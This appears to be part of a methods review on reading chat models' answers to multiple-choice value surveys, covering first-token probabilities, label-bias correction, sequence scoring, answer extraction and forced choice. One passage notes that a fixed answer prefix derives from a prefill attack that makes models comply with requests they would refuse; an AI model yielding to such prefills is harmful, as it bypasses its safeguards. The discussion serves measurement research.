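| Model | Loosest instruction: first token | Loosest instruction: text | Strictest instruction: first token | Strictest instruction: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 1.19 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
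| Llama2-70b-Chat | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

They conclude that text answers are more consistent for every model except Mixtral. The difference is large for the two smaller Llama models and negligible for the older Mistral 7B. For the largest Llama, it almost disappears under the strict instruction.

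A model can also get low entropy by refusing. If it declines a question in all ten orders, its text answer is "Refused" every time and the entropy is zero. The first-token readout still picks a label each time, and may pick a different choice in each order. Part of the advantage of text answers could therefore come from questions the model never answered.

Counting refusals as zero entropy could lower the average substantially. If Llama2-7b-Chat refused the same 51.4% of the questions in every order and answered the rest, an average of 0.41 would mean an entropy of about 0.84 on the questions it answered. That is still well below the first-token figure of 1.19. Under the strictest instruction, the same calculation turns 0.44 into about 0.91, slightly higher than the first-token figure of 0.85. This is close to a worst case, because the refusal rate varied with the instruction and the model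 may have refused some questions in only some orders. The first-token entropy on the answered questions alone could also differ from the overall average. A fair comparison would calculate both entropies on the questions that the model answered in all ten orders.

*Look at the Text* reports a real example of the extreme case. Llama2-7b-Chat refused all 895 of MMLU's moral scenarios, and its written answers received a selection-bias score of zero, the best possible. Wang, Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that first-token accuracy is unreliable on sensitive topics. It is equally a reason for caution about using consistency to measure the quality of text answers.

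### Correcting for label bias with PriDe

Some of the inconsistency in first-token answers comes from a preference for particular labels, which a researcher can try to remove before comparing the two readings. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, developed a method called PriDe for this. It assumes that a label's observed probability is the product of two parts, the model's general preference for the label and its belief about the choice that stands there:

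$$P_{\text{obs}}(d_i \mid q, x^I) = \frac{1}{Z}\; P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q)\; P_{\text{debiased}}(o_{f_I(i)} \mid q)$$

Here $d_i$ is a label, $x^I$ is the question with its choices in order $I$, $o_{f_I(i)}$ is the choice labeled $d_i$ in that order, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

To estimate the model's preference for each label, the researcher takes a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and rotates their choices so that each choice appears once at each label. The contents then affect all the labels equally, so any difference between the labels' average log-probabilities comes from the label preference. The other 95% need only one run each. The researcher divides each label's probability by the estimated preference for that label and rescales the results.

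PriDe needs no answer key, so it can be used on value questions, and it takes much less compute than rotating the choices of every question. But it assumes that the order of the choices does not affect the model's underlying preference among them, which is doubtful for a rating scale because rotation breaks up the scale's order. It also cannot recover an answer that is not reflected in the label probabilities. If the model in the law example has a general label preference of 20%, 10%, 50% and 20%, PriDe removes it and leaves each choice with 25%. The result would then show no preference among the choices, although the model still writes "B".

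Wang, Hu and colleagues compared written, first-token and PriDe-corrected first-token answers from four chat models on MMLU. They grouped the questions by the label of the correct answer, calculated each model's accuracy on each group, and used the standard deviation of the four accuracies to measure selection bias. The two models with mismatch rates above 50%, Gemma-7b-Instruct (56.8%) and Llama2-7b-Chat (51.4%), had less selection bias in their written answers than in their corrected first-token answers. Mistral 7B v0.2 had a mismatch rate of 10.2%. Its written answers had no such advantage, and PriDe further reduced the bias of its first-token answers.

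Other changes to the prompt had similar results. When the researchers shuffled the choices, Gemma's entropy was 0.87 for first-token answers and 0.56 for text answers, while Mistral's was 0.52 for both. Adding "Refused", "I do not know" and "No correct answer" to the choices changed the first-token answers of the Gemma and Llama models on as many as 70% of the questions, but changed their text answers much less often. For Mistral, both kinds of answer changed on about 25.5% of the questions.

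The pattern fits the explanation that first-token answers are less stable when the model does not give its answer in the first token. However, the 50% threshold is based on only two models, and these comparisons used knowledge questions. The bias measure cannot be calculated for a value survey because it requires correct answers. All the models in both studies date from 2023 or early 2024, so their mismatch rates should not be taken as estimates for current models.

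### Later tokens and fixed prefixes

If a model always opens its replies in the same way, the researcher can read the probabilities of a later token instead. Llama 2 starts its replies with a space token, and Gemma usually starts with "Answer:" before it gives the letter. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. The answers became slightly more robust, but were still less robust than those taken from the written replies. This approach needs the answer label to be at the same place in every reply, so it fails when some replies start with a letter and others with "Based on the information provided".

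Writing a fixed prefix such as "My answer is" into the assistant's turn prevents the model from opening with "Sure". Cappelletti and colleagues tested a longer prefix, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", on eight open models and 14 benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, it raised the share of questions where the most probable first token was a label from 9.5% to 99.3%. The prefix also usually improved accuracy more than adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options.

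The prefix's effect varied by model and benchmark. On MMLU, it raised the share of valid first tokens only to 61.9% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 41.2% for Phi-4-14B. On Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations, Mistral-Nemo's share fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.9%. On Moral Stories, which tests moral decisions against an answer key, Gemma-7B's accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 64.3%. A researcher would have to check each model's label probabilities again after adding a prefix.

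On value questions, a prefix can also hide a refusal. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted the technique from an attack that makes models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. When a model would have declined to answer, starting its response with "My answer is" produces a label, and the first-token readout then records a clear opinion. The higher accuracy that prefixes give on knowledge tests doesn't settle whether to report that opinion or the refusal.

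### Scoring whole answers

Another repair is to score the full text of each choice, such as "B. Fairly important", instead of the label alone. The software feeds the prompt and one complete answer to the model, records the probability of each token in the answer, and repeats this for every choice. Longer answers have lower total probabilities, so researchers usually work with perplexity, which averages over the $n$ tokens of an answer:

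$$\mathrm{ppl}(s) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})\Big), \qquad \hat{P}(o_i \mid q) = \frac{\mathrm{ppl}(s_i)^{-1}}{\sum_j \mathrm{ppl}(s_j)^{-1}}$$

A low perplexity means that the model finds the answer likely. With only one token, the result is identical to the first-token readout.

Sequence scoring can be used with base models and with models that no longer answer by letter. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, trained separate versions of a small Qwen model on the web pages that individual people had visited. After this training, on control questions where guessing would get 25% correct, the labels' probabilities gave answers no better than chance, while scoring the text of the options gave 70 to 72% correct.

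The researcher still has to decide how to adjust the scores. When Wigbels and colleagues averaged each option's score per token, training on a person's pages raised the share of the model's answers that matched that person's by 5 percentage points. The improvement disappeared when they also subtracted each option's score after the neutral prompt "Answer:", to remove the advantage of phrases that are common in any context. The same could happen with a rating scale, because "very important" is a more common phrase than "not at all important".

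### Which method is the most stable?

Shen and colleagues compared first-token, sequence and text scoring on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested ten instruction-tuned models, from the Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and several base models. The researchers asked each question with a plain prompt, with a prefix beginning "Certainly!", and with one answered example about animals. They also reversed the options and changed their labels. For the text method, they sampled ten replies at a temperature of 1.0 and counted the answers.

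They measured how often the top answer changed between two versions of a prompt, and how far the whole distribution moved. Sequence scoring was the most stable on average. Its distributions moved less than those of the other methods in every model, and its top answer changed less often in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral when the prompt style changed. Neither text nor first-token scoring was consistently more stable across prompt styles, contrary to *Look at the Text*. In the Llama and Qwen models, however, text was more stable than first-token scoring when the options changed. Larger models were more stable with every method.

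Some of the advantage of sequence scoring may come from the formula. Return to the law example and count each word, the label and the full stop as one token each. Suppose that once the model has written a label, it copies the rest of the choice from the prompt with near certainty. Only the label's probability is then much below 1, and averaging spreads its effect over the whole answer:

| Choice | Tokens | First-token share | Sequence share |
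|---|---|---|---|
| A. Very important | 4 | 20% | 21% |
| B. Fairly important | 4 | 10% | 18% |
| C. Not very important | 5 | 50% | 31% |
| D. Not at all important | 6 | 20% | 30% |

The distribution is much flatter, although the model has not changed. Flat distributions can shift less, so they will look more stable when the prompt changes. A and D started with the same probability, but D now has a larger share because it has more words to copy. The sequence method still gives C, since "Sure! I would choose B" is not one of the answers it scores.

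Shen and colleagues point out that a method always giving every choice the same probability would be perfectly stable and meaningless. Flatter probabilities alone don't explain why the top answer changed less often in three models, so the result probably isn't just an artefact. But the result is weaker evidence for sequence scoring than the distances between distributions suggest.

The comparison also puts text at a disadvantage because ten samples at a temperature of 1.0 will give somewhat different counts even if the prompt stays the same, while the other two methods have no sampling noise. *Look at the Text* avoided this noise by using greedy decoding. Shen and colleagues also split each reply with no valid option equally among all the choices, so a model that always refused would have a perfectly stable, even distribution. The two studies used different questions, models, decoding and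 measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, and neither establishes a ranking that would hold for all value surveys.

Researchers need more than stable answers. When Shen and colleagues added a country to the prompt, the answers moved closer to that country's survey results with nearly every combination of model and method. First-token scoring usually showed the largest improvement, while the text answers of Falcon, Mistral and the largest Llama hardly moved. The researchers also had the models rate actions in everyday situations, such as taking in a spouse's elderly parents or finding them a care home. The correlation between these ratings and the models' survey answers was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, though text answers reached about 0.4 for two of the Qwen models. No method reliably indicated which actions a model would favour.

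The choice of scoring method sometimes makes little difference. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* found the same bias towards popular wrong answers with single-token and full-sequence scoring. Running both as a check takes little extra work if the model's probabilities are available, but even when they agree, the model may give a different answer in writing.

### What the whole distribution describes

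Even when a chat model starts with a label, its probabilities over the labels may not reflect a spread of opinion. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied models that answer surveys in the role of a given person. On more than half of the items in a public-opinion benchmark, a persona gave the same answer every time, and the model's probabilities were concentrated on one option. In every model family they could compare, the instruction-tuned models matched human distributions less well than their base models, and the gap widened with each further stage of training.

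If a chat model gives "fairly important" 99% and its base model gives it 45%, training may have made all the model's answers more concentrated without strengthening its view of the law in particular. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found the same concentration on school mathematics problems. The base version of Gemma 4 31B spread its probability over many first tokens, while the instruction-tuned version put nearly all of it on one. Forcing the tuned model to start with a less likely token barely affected whether it got the right answer. For replies of this kind, the first token's probability shows how the model is likely to begin but little about its final answer.

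Jang and colleagues asked the model to describe the distribution of answers in a single reply, which more than halved the error in matching human survey results compared with combining the answers of many personas. However, this method predicts how people answer and does not measure the model's own default answer.

### Models that return few probabilities or none

Anyone who runs an open model themselves can read all of its token probabilities. Commercial providers return much less. At the time of *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI still limited ChatGPT's probabilities to five tokens, and Gemini returned none.

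In the law example, the top five tokens are "Sure" and the four labels, so no label is missing. If there were a fifth choice, the list would leave out at least one label. A missing label can be no more probable than the least probable token in the list, and the missing labels' combined probability can be no more than 1 minus the list's total. Missing labels hardly matter if the returned labels add up to 0.999, but one could change the result if they add up to 0.10.

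Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show that first-token readout can still work with recent commercial models. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse and told them to reply with only a number. They received probabilities for the top five tokens from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, eight from Grok 4.1 Fast and 20 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran Llama 4 themselves. The two answer labels had an average total probability of 0.9999 for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, 0.989 for Gemini and 0.984 for Llama 4.

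With so much probability on the labels, the model almost always starts with one of them. This nearly eliminates the problem of the missing "Sure", but selection bias remains. The researchers derived rankings of seven moral principles from the models' choices, and in 26 of 30 cases, swapping the positions of the two violations changed the ranking or the way in which the choices failed to form one.

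In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) read answers on a seven-point scale from the first token's probabilities. They gave any label missing from the list of returned tokens a probability of practically zero. GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max returned only five tokens, so at least two points on the scale were always missing, but Wang and Koch checked that the returned tokens covered more than 99% of the probability on the scale.

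Anthropic's Claude returns no token probabilities, so Wasson and colleagues left it out. Wang and Koch included Claude Sonnet 4.5 by sampling 20 replies to each prompt and counting the answers, so each reply accounts for 5% of the measured distribution. An answer with a true probability of 2% would be missing from about two-thirds of such samples, whereas a first-token readout would show it. Differences between Claude and the other models in how concentrated their answers are could therefore partly reflect the different measurement methods.

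### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons before it replies, the first token's probabilities describe how the reasoning will start, before the model has worked out an answer. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in every model because they could not obtain the probabilities that follow the reasoning. They acknowledge that models allowed to reason have reached different conclusions in other studies. Libovický found that World Values Survey results differed significantly depending on whether models answered directly or reasoned first, and recommends letting them reason and sampling dozens of replies.

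With access to the probabilities after the reasoning, a researcher could read the labels there. But one passage of reasoning is only one of many the model could have generated. The probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all of them:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r)$$

where $r$ is a possible passage of reasoning. If a passage ends with "so B fits best", B will have a probability close to 1, even if the model would have argued for C in half of its other attempts. To see that split, the researcher has to generate the reasoning many times and extract an answer from each reply.

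## Extracting the answer from the written response

Generating full replies captures answers that come after an opening like "Sure", but the researcher then has to turn each reply into a choice. A person can easily see that "Sure! I would choose B, fairly important" means B. But a survey with hundreds of questions, several option orders and repeated samples produces too many replies to read, so a program has to extract the choices, and the replies vary more than most programs can handle.

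Wang and colleagues quote some of the replies they received to prompts that asked for only a single letter. One model chose "somewhat favorable" as its opinion of NATO, then added that it has no personal opinions. Another, asked how other countries view the United States under Joe Biden, chose both C and D and mentioned the other three letters further down, so every option label appears in the reply. A model asked how likely it was to move to a different community ended up offering to gather people's opinions on China. Models can also give the wording of a choice without its letter, or discuss every choice before settling on one.

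### Five replies to the law question

Suppose a model gives five replies to the question about obeying an unjust law, where A ("very important") scores 4 and D ("not at all important") scores 1. Three simple rules can be used to extract the answers. The first-letter rule takes the first standalone capital A, B, C or D, and the last-letter rule takes the last one. The option-text rule looks for the exact wording of a choice, ignoring capitalization. Each rule leaves out replies where it finds no match.

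| Reply | Intended answer | First letter | Last letter | Option text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B" | B, score 3 | B, score 3 | B, score 3 | none |
| "Sure! I would say B. Fairly important." | B, score 3 | B, score 3 | B, score 3 | B, score 3 |
| "A case can be made for both sides, but I lean towards C." | C, score 2 | A, score 4 | C, score 2 | none |
| "Fairly important, though A is defensible." | B, score 3 | A, score 4 | A, score 4 | B, score 3 |
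| "As an AI I have no personal values." | none | none | none | none |
| Mean score | 2.75 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The replies are the same in every column, but the first-letter rule makes the model look much more deferential to the law than it is. Although the other two rules both give 3.0, their agreement doesn't confirm that figure because they make different errors. The last-letter rule misreads one reply. The option-text rule drops two replies that contain an answer, including the only one that favours "not very important". It misreads none, so checking only the answers it extracted would reveal no errors.

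Small details of a rule matter too. If the letter rules did not require the capital to stand alone, both would find an A in "As an AI", and the refusal would count as the strongest possible deference to the law. Jo, Lee and colleagues describe a similar weakness in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used toolkit for testing language models, in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025). The toolkit's more flexible rule tended to pick up the last capital letter from any text, so they wrote a version that accepts only single letters.

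### Ordered patterns

The usual way to write such rules is with regular expressions, which are formal descriptions of text patterns. A researcher lists several of them, from the strictest to the loosest, and the program tries them in order and stops at the first match. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, use a list of 18. For the law question, a short list could be:

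1. The whole reply is a single letter from A to D.
2. A letter follows "I would say" or "I lean towards".
3. The reply contains the exact wording of one choice.

This list classifies all five replies correctly and gives the intended mean of 2.75. The patterns were written to fit those replies, however, so this result is no evidence that the list works on others. A sixth reply, "I would say B for most laws, but for an unjust one, D", matches the second pattern and is recorded as B. Researchers therefore need to test the list on replies they did not look at while writing it.

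Matching the wording of the choices can give the wrong answer on rating scales. "Not very important" contains "very important", so a program that searches for the choices in order from A to D will record "C. Not very important" as A and add two points to the score. Searching for the longer phrases first prevents this. Negation causes the same kind of error when a program matches letters, as when it records "I would not choose A" as A.

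Patterns can also distort comparisons between models. Wang, Hu and colleagues point out that every model has its own response style, so patterns need manual adjustment. If a researcher develops the patterns on one model's replies and applies them to another's, part of the difference between the models' scores may come from how often the patterns fail on each.

A rule can also score all the choices and pick the best match, as Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, do. Their program cleans the reply, puts it in lower case and removes the punctuation. It then splits each choice into its label and words, and calculates what share of them occur in the reply:

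$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{\text{number of parts of } o \text{ found in the reply}}{\text{number of parts of } o}$$

The highest score wins. If nothing matches or two choices tie, the program records "none".

For the law question, this rule gives the correct answer for the first two replies and no answer for the refusal. In "A case can be made for both sides, but I lean towards C", the article "A" matches the label of the first choice once the text is in lower case. Choice A scores 1/3 because one of its three parts ("a", "very", "important") matches, while C scores 1/4 because one of its four parts matches, so the program records A. In "Fairly important, though A is defensible", A and B both score 2/3, and the tie counts as no answer. The mean is 3.33.

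Stroligo and colleagues tested the rule on a questionnaire with numbered choices such as "3. sometimes" and "5. very often". These problems rarely arise there because digits aren't also English words and most of the choices share no words with each other. On a scale where every choice contains "important", the same program has fewer distinctive words to tell the choices apart.

### Trained classifiers

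A classifier learns from examples how people would read a reply. To build theirs, Wang and colleagues took 414 replies from each of five chat models, 2,070 in all. One annotator matched each reply to a choice or marked it as uninterpretable, and a second reviewed the labels. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral 7B, one of the models they were studying, to read a reply with its list of choices and return the right letter. They used the first token of the classifier's output as the answer. This is much safer than using a chat model's first token, because they had trained the classifier to start with a letter.

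*R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Borin and colleagues, 2025) uses a design that works with any number of choices. A classifier receives the reply with each choice in turn and estimates the probability that the two correspond. If one choice is clearly the most probable, the program records it. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, with an entropy above 0.359, the program rejects the reply as inconclusive.

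The weak point of this design is the threshold, because a classifier can be confident about a reply that contains no answer, which keeps the entropy too low to reject it. Stroligo and colleagues tried three versions of the design on two sets of exam questions, and none identified any of the replies without a valid answer. They suspect that the thresholds, which they had set by experiment, were too high. On a value survey, such a classifier would record refusals as opinions.

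A trained classifier may also fail on replies unlike those it learned from. Encouragingly, classifiers that Wang, Hu and colleagues trained on 2,000 replies from Llama 2 and Mistral models did comparably well on replies from Gemma, which was not in the training data. The classifiers also had separate categories for refusals, "I do not know" and "no correct answer", instead of grouping them all as failures. However, the questions came from MMLU, which has an answer key, and the three model families were about the same age. Replies that contain long reasoning could be much harder for the same classifiers.

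### A second language model as extractor

Another language model can identify the choice in each reply without any training for the task. The researcher gives it the reply and an instruction to identify the choice. Anything else in the prompt affects the kinds of errors the model makes.

*QSTN* (2025) presents a software package for running questionnaires on language models. The default extraction prompt in its source code includes the survey question, the possible answers and the reply. With this information, the extractor can match "it matters a fair amount" to B, but it could also answer the survey question itself instead of extracting the answer from the reply.

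Molfese and colleagues found that xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, sometimes solved questions that had an answer key instead of reporting the answer in the reply. It also missed contradictions and replies that named several choices. On a knowledge test, an extractor that solves the questions raises the scores of models that got them wrong. On a value survey, it would replace the model's answer with its own, most likely when the reply is unclear, and the results for every model in the study would shift towards the extractor's values.

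An extractor is less likely to answer the question itself if the prompt leaves the question out. The extraction prompt in *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) includes only the reply and asks for the number of the selected option, several numbers if the reply selects several, or a code for no clear answer. This works for replies that name an option. It doesn't work for a reply like "it matters a fair amount", because the prompt doesn't show which option has that meaning.

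*Survey Response Generation* (2025) lets the model answer survey questions freely, then uses a second prompt to ask whether its statement expresses a preference for exactly one of the answer options. That wording suits value questions better than "Which option is correct?" because it allows the extractor to report that a reply supports both C and D. The extractor would still have to decide whether "Fairly important, though A is defensible" expresses one preference or two.

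Stroligo and colleagues note that using a model to extract answers creates a regress, because the extractor's replies also need cleaning. A short code is easier to parse than an opinion, but the extractor can also add an explanation, misspell the code or refuse to handle a sensitive question. Researchers need to count these cases separately, since otherwise they look like refusals by the model under study.

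### Evidence from judges that know the answer

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European open model, also uses language models to assess the answers on all its benchmarks except translation, because rule-based extraction was unreliable for models that did not format their output correctly. It averages the verdicts of three large models and reports that these verdicts correlated substantially better with human judgments than rule-based extraction did.

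This finding concerns questions with an answer key. The judges receive the question, the reply and the correct answer, and decide whether the reply matches the correct answer. If that answer is "Jupiter", a judge can check whether a rambling reply settles on Jupiter and ignore the rest. A value question has no correct answer, so the judge has to pick one of several choices that may differ only in degree, and its agreement with people could be much lower. The EuroLLM result is a good reason to distrust rule-based extraction on badly formatted replies, but it does not validate model-based extraction for value surveys.

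### Fallbacks and random answers

Pattern matching takes little compute and is easy to inspect, while language models can handle unusual wording, so some researchers combine them. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), which tests models on questions whose listed options may all be wrong, uses patterns for the straightforward replies and GPT-4-Turbo for the difficult ones. GPT-4-Turbo can return A, B or a third code that covers both a different answer and no answer.

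Overall accuracy can be misleading for a combined extractor. If patterns handle 90% of the replies with 99% accuracy and a language model handles the rest with 70% accuracy, the total is 96.1%. On topics where models hedge a lot, most replies could go to the language model, and accuracy on those topics would fall toward 70%. Researchers should therefore check the language model separately, on the replies that actually reach it.

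The worst fallback is to pick a random choice when extraction fails. This keeps the dataset complete, and it does limited harm on a knowledge test with four choices, because random picks are correct about 25% of the time and the researcher can correct for that. On a value survey, however, it adds made-up opinions to the data and pulls the average on the law question towards 2.5, just as answering by letter does in a counterbalanced survey.

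Two models might both choose "very important" every time they give an answer, while extraction fails on 5% of the first model's replies and 40% of the second's. If each failed reply is replaced with a random choice, their expected scores are 3.93 and 3.4. The second model then appears to care less about obeying the law, when it only refused more often or wrote in a style the patterns did not cover. Dividing each failed reply equally among the choices, as Shen and colleagues did, has the same expected effect on the mean but adds no random noise.

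When a response has no single clear answer, the extractor should return "no answer" with the reason, such as a refusal, two choices or a cut-off reply, and leave its treatment to the scoring step. Recording A by default would add a preference for A that the model may not have.

### Why two validation studies disagree

Wang and colleagues compared several extractors with their human labels on the OpinionQA replies. One extractor was a simple rule that searched for a capital letter formatted as an option label. They also tested Mistral 7B as an extractor without fine-tuning, with either no examples or four worked examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on labelled replies.

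| Extractor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| String matching | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, four examples | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 80 replies | 97% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 replies | 99% |

These figures strongly support training a classifier, but Stroligo and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite. They compared their word-matching rule with several small classifiers on three sets of replies. One set had 1,068 replies to the Regulatory Focus Questionnaire, which asks people how often they have, for instance, accomplished things that motivated them or broken their parents' rules. The questionnaire has no answer key and is the closest of the three sources to a value survey. The other sets had 481 replies to school science questions and 498 replies to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models that wrote the replies ranged from small Qwen models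 to Gemini 3 Pro.

The rule performed best overall. Its accuracy on the questionnaire was 96%. The best classifier on that set matched this, but its accuracy fell to 60% and 59% on the other two sets. A larger classifier reached 83% and 65% on those two sets, but only 90% on the questionnaire.

Differences in how the studies treated refusals probably explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues counted a reply such as "I don't have personal opinions" as choosing the lettered option "Refused", so a rule that looks for letters misclassifies it. Their rule reached only 25% on Llama2-7b-Chat, which often refused, compared with 72% on Llama2-13b-Chat. Stroligo and colleagues put refusals in the category "none", so a rule that finds no answer in the reply classifies it correctly.

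The two rules also worked differently. A search for a letter misses an answer such as "Fairly important", while the rule of Stroligo and colleagues uses the label and the wording together. The 55% comes from one rather crude rule, so it is little evidence of how well a careful one would have done.

The classifiers differed just as much in size and training data. Wang and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on real replies from the same models they tested it on. Stroligo and colleagues used classifiers with 12 to 125 million parameters and trained them on more than 35,000 examples, most of them made by inserting answer options into prewritten sentences like "The evidence strongly supports 3. sometimes". Wang's classifier reached 97% with only 80 real replies, while Stroligo's did not beat a simple rule with tens of thousands of artificial ones, so real replies look far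 more useful. The difference in model size could explain part of this, and neither study separated its effect from that of the training data.

Both sets of figures probably overstate accuracy somewhat. Wang and colleagues had about 80 test replies per model. When a reply named two choices, they accepted either as correct, so their 99% doesn't show that the classifier can recognise a split answer. Stroligo and colleagues discarded the replies on which their annotators disagreed (less than 10% of the total), and some of those were presumably the ambiguous ones from which it is hardest to extract an answer. They also note that the labels depend on conventions, such as whether a bare "(3)" counts as "3. sometimes", and that a more lenient convention might have favoured the classifiers.

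For short, well-formatted replies, a rule that uses both the label and the wording is a reasonable choice and is easy to understand. Where refusals and paraphrases are common, training a classifier on a modest number of real replies is likely to be worth the effort. The 35% for the untrained Mistral 7B is a reason not to use just any available language model for extraction, although it is weak evidence about the much stronger models researchers can use now.

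### Answers at the end of long reasoning

Reasoning models make extraction harder because they discuss the choices before giving a final answer. On the law question, a model might write "The answer is A if stability comes first", argue against that for a page and conclude with C. The reply then contains a correctly formatted answer that differs from its final one.

Jo and colleagues tested how much the extraction rule matters with five open reasoning models, three from the Qwen3 family and two smaller ones trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. They applied five rules to the models' MMLU answers, and the ranking of the models changed with the rule. Under the strictest rule, which required a phrase like "The answer is", Qwen3-8B came first, ahead of the 32B and 14B versions. Under a rule that accepted more phrases, the 14B version came first and the 8B version third.

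On MMLU-Pro, the differences were enormous. These are the scores for Qwen3-32B:

| Extraction method | Score on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Strict phrase such as "The answer is" | 15.3% |
| Option letter in brackets | 47.2% |
| Last single capital letter | 66.8% |
| Wider range of answer phrases | 68.4% |
| Asking the model to restate its answer | 77.0% |

The researchers counted a reply as wrong when a rule found no answer in it, so much of the variation comes from missing answers. A value survey has no wrong answers, so these replies would be dropped, and the researcher would report only the opinions in the replies that matched the rule.

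One reply from Qwen3-32B illustrates the other errors. The model gave its final answer as the text of an option in mathematical formatting, without the letter. The strict rule found no answer. The rule with more answer phrases found one in the reasoning instead of the final reply, and the last-letter rule took the "C" of a physical unit for option C. Removing the reasoning before extraction is a sensible precaution whenever the output marks where it ends, but here it would have prevented only the second error.

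Jo and colleagues propose asking the model again instead of using extraction rules. They give the model its original prompt and complete output, switch reasoning off, and add "Answer:". They then read the probabilities of the labels at that point, or extract the answer from the model's much shorter second response. Compared with the best rule for each model, this method raised accuracy on MMLU by 1.2 to 5.0 points. With it, accuracy also increased with size across the three Qwen3 models. They take this as a sign that the method works, but it is weak evidence because a larger model need not be better on every test.

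A human check is more convincing. The researchers took 300 replies from three models where the best extraction rule and the restated answer disagreed, and read the reasoning to see which answer the model had reached. The restated answer matched their reading far more often than the rule's answer did.

All of this evidence comes from questions with an answer key, and the method has particular risks for value questions. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the restated answer sometimes differs from the one the model explicitly gave. The extra call may in effect produce a new answer, influenced by the earlier reasoning. Their results give this some support. R1-Llama-8B, the weakest of the five models, scored 68.8% on MMLU when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them, so Qwen3-8B probably corrected some of the answers it was supposed to report. On a value survey, a second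 model could change the opinions in the same way, with no rise in accuracy to reveal it. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps, which seems essential for value questions.

Incomplete reasoning is a related problem. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, between 2.8% and 6.8% of the outputs ended before the reasoning did, mostly because the model started repeating itself. For three of the five models, the best rule found no answer in 31% to 55% of these outputs. Asking the model for an answer at that point produces one, and doing so improved the scores on MMLU. On the law question, however, it would record a preference the model had not yet reached, and adding "Answer:" after a refusal would force a choice. It is safer to raise the token limit, run the question again, and count the outputs that still don't finish.

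### Checking the extractor on the survey itself

No published accuracy figure can replace a check on the replies from the survey at hand, because the errors depend on the choices, the models and the prompt. The check also has to show which answers the extractor confuses. Let $r_{ij}$ be the share of extracted answers that mean choice $i$ but come out as choice $j$, and let $s_i$ and $s_j$ be the scores of those choices. Misreadings then change the mean by

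$$\Delta = \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}\,(s_j - s_i)$$

In the five-reply example, the first-letter rule reads one C as A, which adds two points, and one B as A, which adds one. Averaged over the four extracted answers, these errors add 0.75, the difference between 2.75 and 3.5. Two extractors with the same accuracy can affect the mean very differently. Suppose both misread 4% of the answers. One might confuse B with C equally often in each direction, leaving the mean unchanged, while the other's errors might all be reading "not very important" as "very important", raising the mean by 0.08.

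The formula covers only misreadings. The option-text rule's errors are all dropped answers, so the formula gives zero for it even though the mean is off by 0.25. The researcher therefore also needs to compare the intended answers in the replies the extractor read with those in the replies it dropped.

To get these numbers, people have to label a random sample of replies from every model and every version of the prompt, without seeing the extractor's output. It helps to have two people label the sample independently and to keep the replies they disagree on, since these show how much of the survey has no single right reading. Labeling a further sample of replies on which two extractors give different answers finds errors faster, as in the check by Jo and colleagues, but it can't replace the random sample because it misses every error that both extractors make.

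The sample must also be large enough. If an extractor makes no errors on 80 replies, its true error rate could still be almost 4%, at the 95% confidence level. With no errors on 300 replies, the upper limit is about 1%. Publishing the raw responses and the extractor takes little effort and lets other researchers repeat the extraction with a different method, which they can't do if the dataset contains only the extracted letters.

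## Forcing a choice, and whether the forced answer is the model's own

Extraction is trivial when the model returns one of the choices and nothing else. Researchers often use "forced choice" for every method of getting such an answer, but some methods change the prompt and others limit what the model can write.

The mildest way to force a choice is to instruct the model to choose, as with "choose one of the options" in the law prompt. Pressure wording goes further by ruling out neutrality or attaching a penalty to it, as in "You have to pick one of the four options". Both are only text in the prompt, so a chat model can ignore them and reply that it depends on the law. Restricted decoding instead blocks every token that can't lead to a permitted answer as the model generates, so the model returns one of the choices even if it would otherwise have declined.

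When a model ignores an instruction to choose an option, the researcher can read the reply and count it as a failure to choose. Restricted decoding prevents such replies, so a dataset of 1,000 restricted answers looks the same whether the model would have chosen an option every time without the restriction or never.

### What happens to the blocked replies

Suppose the researcher wants the answer to the law question in JSON, a text format that programs can read without guesswork. A schema lists what the output may contain. Written informally, it could be:

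```
{"answer": "Very important" | "Fairly important" |
           "Not very important" | "Not at all important"}
```

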